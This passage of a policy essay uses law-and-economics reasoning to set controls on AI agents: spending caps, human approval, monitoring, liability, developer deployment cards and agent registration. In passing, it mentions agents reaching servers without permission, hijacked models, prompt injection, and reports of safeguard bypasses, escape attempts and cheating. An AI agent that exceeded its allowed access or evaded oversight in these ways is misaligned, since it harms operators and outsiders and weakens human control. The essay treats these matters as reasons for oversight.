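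Even if the hospital can pay, damages only partly make up for a death. D'Antoni and Tabbach show in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* that in such cases negligence law alone can lead to inefficient choices, and that combining it with regulation may be best. Their model fits this case only loosely, because it concerns victims who can change their exposure to a risk, and a patient attached to a drug pump mostly can't.

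Waiting for approval can also harm patients. If the system crashes at three in the morning, the agent should be able to restore the last version people tested without waiting for approval, but it should not be able to write a new one.

In the last case, an agent orders a dangerous pathogen for a laboratory. All of Shavell's factors favour prior limits. The buyer knows why it wants the material, but a dangerous buyer will lie about it. No buyer could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and investigators might never find out where it started. Checking orders is also a small burden compared with the possible harm. A supplier that received 50 such orders a month and spent two hours on each would need 100 hours of staff time a month.

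The table gives the controls that follow for each action.

| Action | Identification | Permission | Human approval | Monitoring | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 refundable purchase | A working payment account | Monthly spending cap | None | Monthly statement | Enough for most errors, mainly through refunds |
| $50,000 transfer | Verified operator and recipient | Approved recipients and a daily limit | A call before a large or unusual payment | The bank compares payments with past ones and delays suspicious ones | Operator pays for its errors; important for setting the right limits |
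| Change to a hospital's live system | Hospital, agent and named approver | Agent edits a test copy and can restore the last tested version | An engineer and a clinician approve each new version | Constant checks on doses, with an automatic return to the old version | Hospital and supplier answer for carelessness, but money can't undo a death |
| Order for hazardous biological material | Verified person and laboratory | Agent may prepare an order but not place it | Laboratory's safety officer and the supplier | Supplier screens and records every order | Mostly criminal penalties; damages would be far too small |

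The identification column follows the suggestion of Hadfield and colleagues that identity checks should be stricter for more consequential actions.

Price is a poor guide to which row an action belongs in. A hazardous sample could cost as little as the lamp, so an agent allowed to buy anything under $100 might be able to order one. The office therefore needs a list of permitted suppliers or products as well as a price cap.

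Gleb Tsipursky, whose job is helping organisations adopt AI, proposes a similar scale in an opinion piece for Common Dreams. He would lightly regulate an agent that summarises a memo. An agent that can run code, spend money or change infrastructure would need isolation, limited credentials, human approval and a reliable shut-off. He argues that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, because an agent either can or can't reach a protected database.

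That is a good reason to regulate access instead of waiting for agreement on what counts as superintelligence. But an agent can have more access than its operator intends. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers without permission. A regulator therefore has to test what an agent can reach, as well as read the list of what the operator allowed.

### What a cap on losses changes

The small bookkeeping firm from earlier had $500,000 in assets and a 5% yearly chance of losing $2 million of its clients' money. Suppose its bank now caps the amount the agent can lose at $400,000, and the yearly chance of a loss stays at 5%.

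| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of the largest loss that the firm could pay | 25% | 100% |

The expected loss falls by $80,000 a year whatever the firm thinks about the courts. The firm could now also pay for the whole loss, so it is no longer judgment-proof for this risk.

The cap also changes which other precautions are worthwhile. The $40,000 reviewer, who cuts the chance of a loss from 5% to 1%, prevented $80,000 of expected harm a year without the cap but prevents only $16,000 with it. That is less than the reviewer costs, so the firm, which wouldn't have hired one even without the cap, is now right not to.

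The firm has little reason to ask for the cap. With an 80% chance of being held liable, it expects to pay $20,000 a year without the cap and $16,000 with it. It would reject the cap if delays to legitimate payments cost it more than $4,000 a year, even though the cap would make its clients much safer. A firm with ample assets would save $64,000 a year and would probably accept the cap. The operators that most need a cap are therefore the least likely to choose one, which is the main argument for having a bank or the law impose it.

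The calculation assumes that the cap limits the total loss. A daily limit of $50,000 keeps the loss to $400,000 only if someone notices the fraud within eight days. If nobody notices for 40 days, the loss is $2 million again. The firm might also watch the agent less closely because the cap makes it feel safe, but the chance of a loss would have to rise from 5% to 25% before the expected loss returned to $100,000.

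### How limits and liability support each other

Liability gives an operator with enough assets a reason to set tight limits and keep them up to date. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made harm from agents foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and let someone withdraw it. They extend the argument to agents that employees use without permission, because directors must take reasonable steps to learn what happens in their company. This is their reading of existing case law, and courts have not yet applied it to many agents.

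Limits also make lawsuits easier to decide. If the bookkeeping firm's agent pays a fraudster, the bank's record of permissions shows whether the firm had authorised payments to that account. The agent's log may show that the agent read a forged invoice a minute earlier. The clients could use the same records to show that the firm had raised the limit the week before, against its bank's advice. A firm that expects its records to be used against it may be tempted to keep fewer, so courts should be able to draw conclusions against an operator whose logs are missing.

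Revocation gives a court's decision immediate effect. If a judge orders the firm to stop using the agent for payments, the firm may take days to comply, or may ignore the order. If the judge also sends the order to the bank, the bank can withdraw the agent's mandate and refuse its next payment.

### Should meeting a standard reduce liability?

Businesses that follow an official standard for agents have a reasonable case for wanting protection from lawsuits in return. If they can't tell what a court will require, they may spend too much on precautions or avoid useful agents. A promise of protection might also persuade a small business to install controls it would otherwise ignore, and insurers could price its risk more easily.

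If meeting the minimum standard were a complete defence, businesses might do only what it required. In the earlier example, the firm reviewed 20% of payments under a 5% minimum because a court might still have found 5% careless. With a complete defence, it would have no reason to review more than 5%. The state could raise the minimum to 20%, but that would be excessive for firms whose agents make only small payments. Kolstad and colleagues noted in 1987 that no court accepted compliance with a regulatory standard as a complete defence to negligence, and their case for a low minimum relies on this.

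Standards also become outdated. A rule written before a new kind of prompt injection appears may protect a company that knew about the attack and did nothing.

A partial defence is more reasonable. A court could treat compliance with the standard as evidence of care, but let the victim show that the operator knew of a danger the standard missed. Failing to meet the standard could count heavily against the operator. Businesses would still face some uncertainty, though less than they do now.

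A complete defence would weaken deterrence less where liability hardly influences anyone, for example because no defendant could pay. Nearly all the deterrence then comes from a strict rule, and operators do no more than it requires anyway. But victims would lose even the small compensation they might have received, so there is still little reason to grant the defence.

### Who should set the limits

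Operators want to set their own limits because they know their business. The shop and the payroll company need different checks, and an official who has visited neither can't easily tell which checks each one needs. But operators protect themselves first, and some have little to lose if they are held liable.

Shavell extends his model by dividing the harm into a part that only the firm can observe and a part common to all firms that only the regulator can observe. If firms underestimate the common part, they take too little care even when they expect to pay in full, and a regulator can correct this by raising the standard. With agents, the common part might be how badly a model behaves after someone hijacks it. Operators usually don't know this, but the developer is likely to learn it before any regulator because it can see incidents at thousands of customers.

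One way to share that knowledge is the "model deployment card" that Hadfield and colleagues propose. A developer would publish it each quarter and report, for example, successful attempts to bypass safeguards, attempts by agents to escape, and cheating. Operators could tighten their limits in response. The cards would be voluntary at first, so a developer could leave out bad figures, and auditors would have to check the rest.

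Developers can also build limits into the model. Hadfield and colleagues suggest training agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a person has explicitly told them to go ahead. This limit would apply to every customer, including careless ones. But someone could remove it by retraining an open-weight model, and a developer that earns money from each action has a reason to keep its limits loose.

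Only the state can protect outsiders even if the operator and developer both object. But it is slow and can't write detailed rules for every business. A sensible division would have the state set minimum limits on actions that can kill people or cause losses that operators can't pay for, and have developers supply cautious default settings. Operators could then tighten those settings freely, but loosen them only to the legal minimum. For the lamp, the operator can decide everything.

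### Refusing agents that have not registered

A service that refuses unregistered agents can identify whom to sue and can cut off an operator that misbehaves. Blycha and colleagues propose that organisations admit only registered agents. When registration is voluntary, the operators most likely to cause harm have the least reason to sign up. Services would also solve this problem if they generally refused unregistered agents.

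Objectors worry partly about privacy and cost. Every shop would have to check its human visitors too, and anyone using an agent to compare lamp prices would have to register it and would gain almost no protection.

Refusing payments from unregistered agents can also increase losses. Hadfield and colleagues fear that strict limits on payments would drive agents to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks, little oversight and no way to reverse a transaction. Suppose unregistered agents make 100 fraudulent bank payments of $1,000 each, and the banks recover 40% of the money. The victims lose $60,000. Now suppose the banks refuse these agents, which stops 30 of the frauds and moves the other 70 to cryptocurrency. None of that money is recovered, so the victims lose $70,000. Refusal would have to stop more than 40 of the frauds to reduce the total loss.

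These objections are strong for ordinary purchases and weaker for large transfers, since a bank already has to know its customers and can ask which of them an agent works for. They are weakest for hazardous biological material, because suppliers receive few orders, customers have no good reason to be anonymous, and one mistake could be catastrophic. But the rule has to cover every supplier, since a dangerous buyer will go to any supplier that still accepts anonymous orders.
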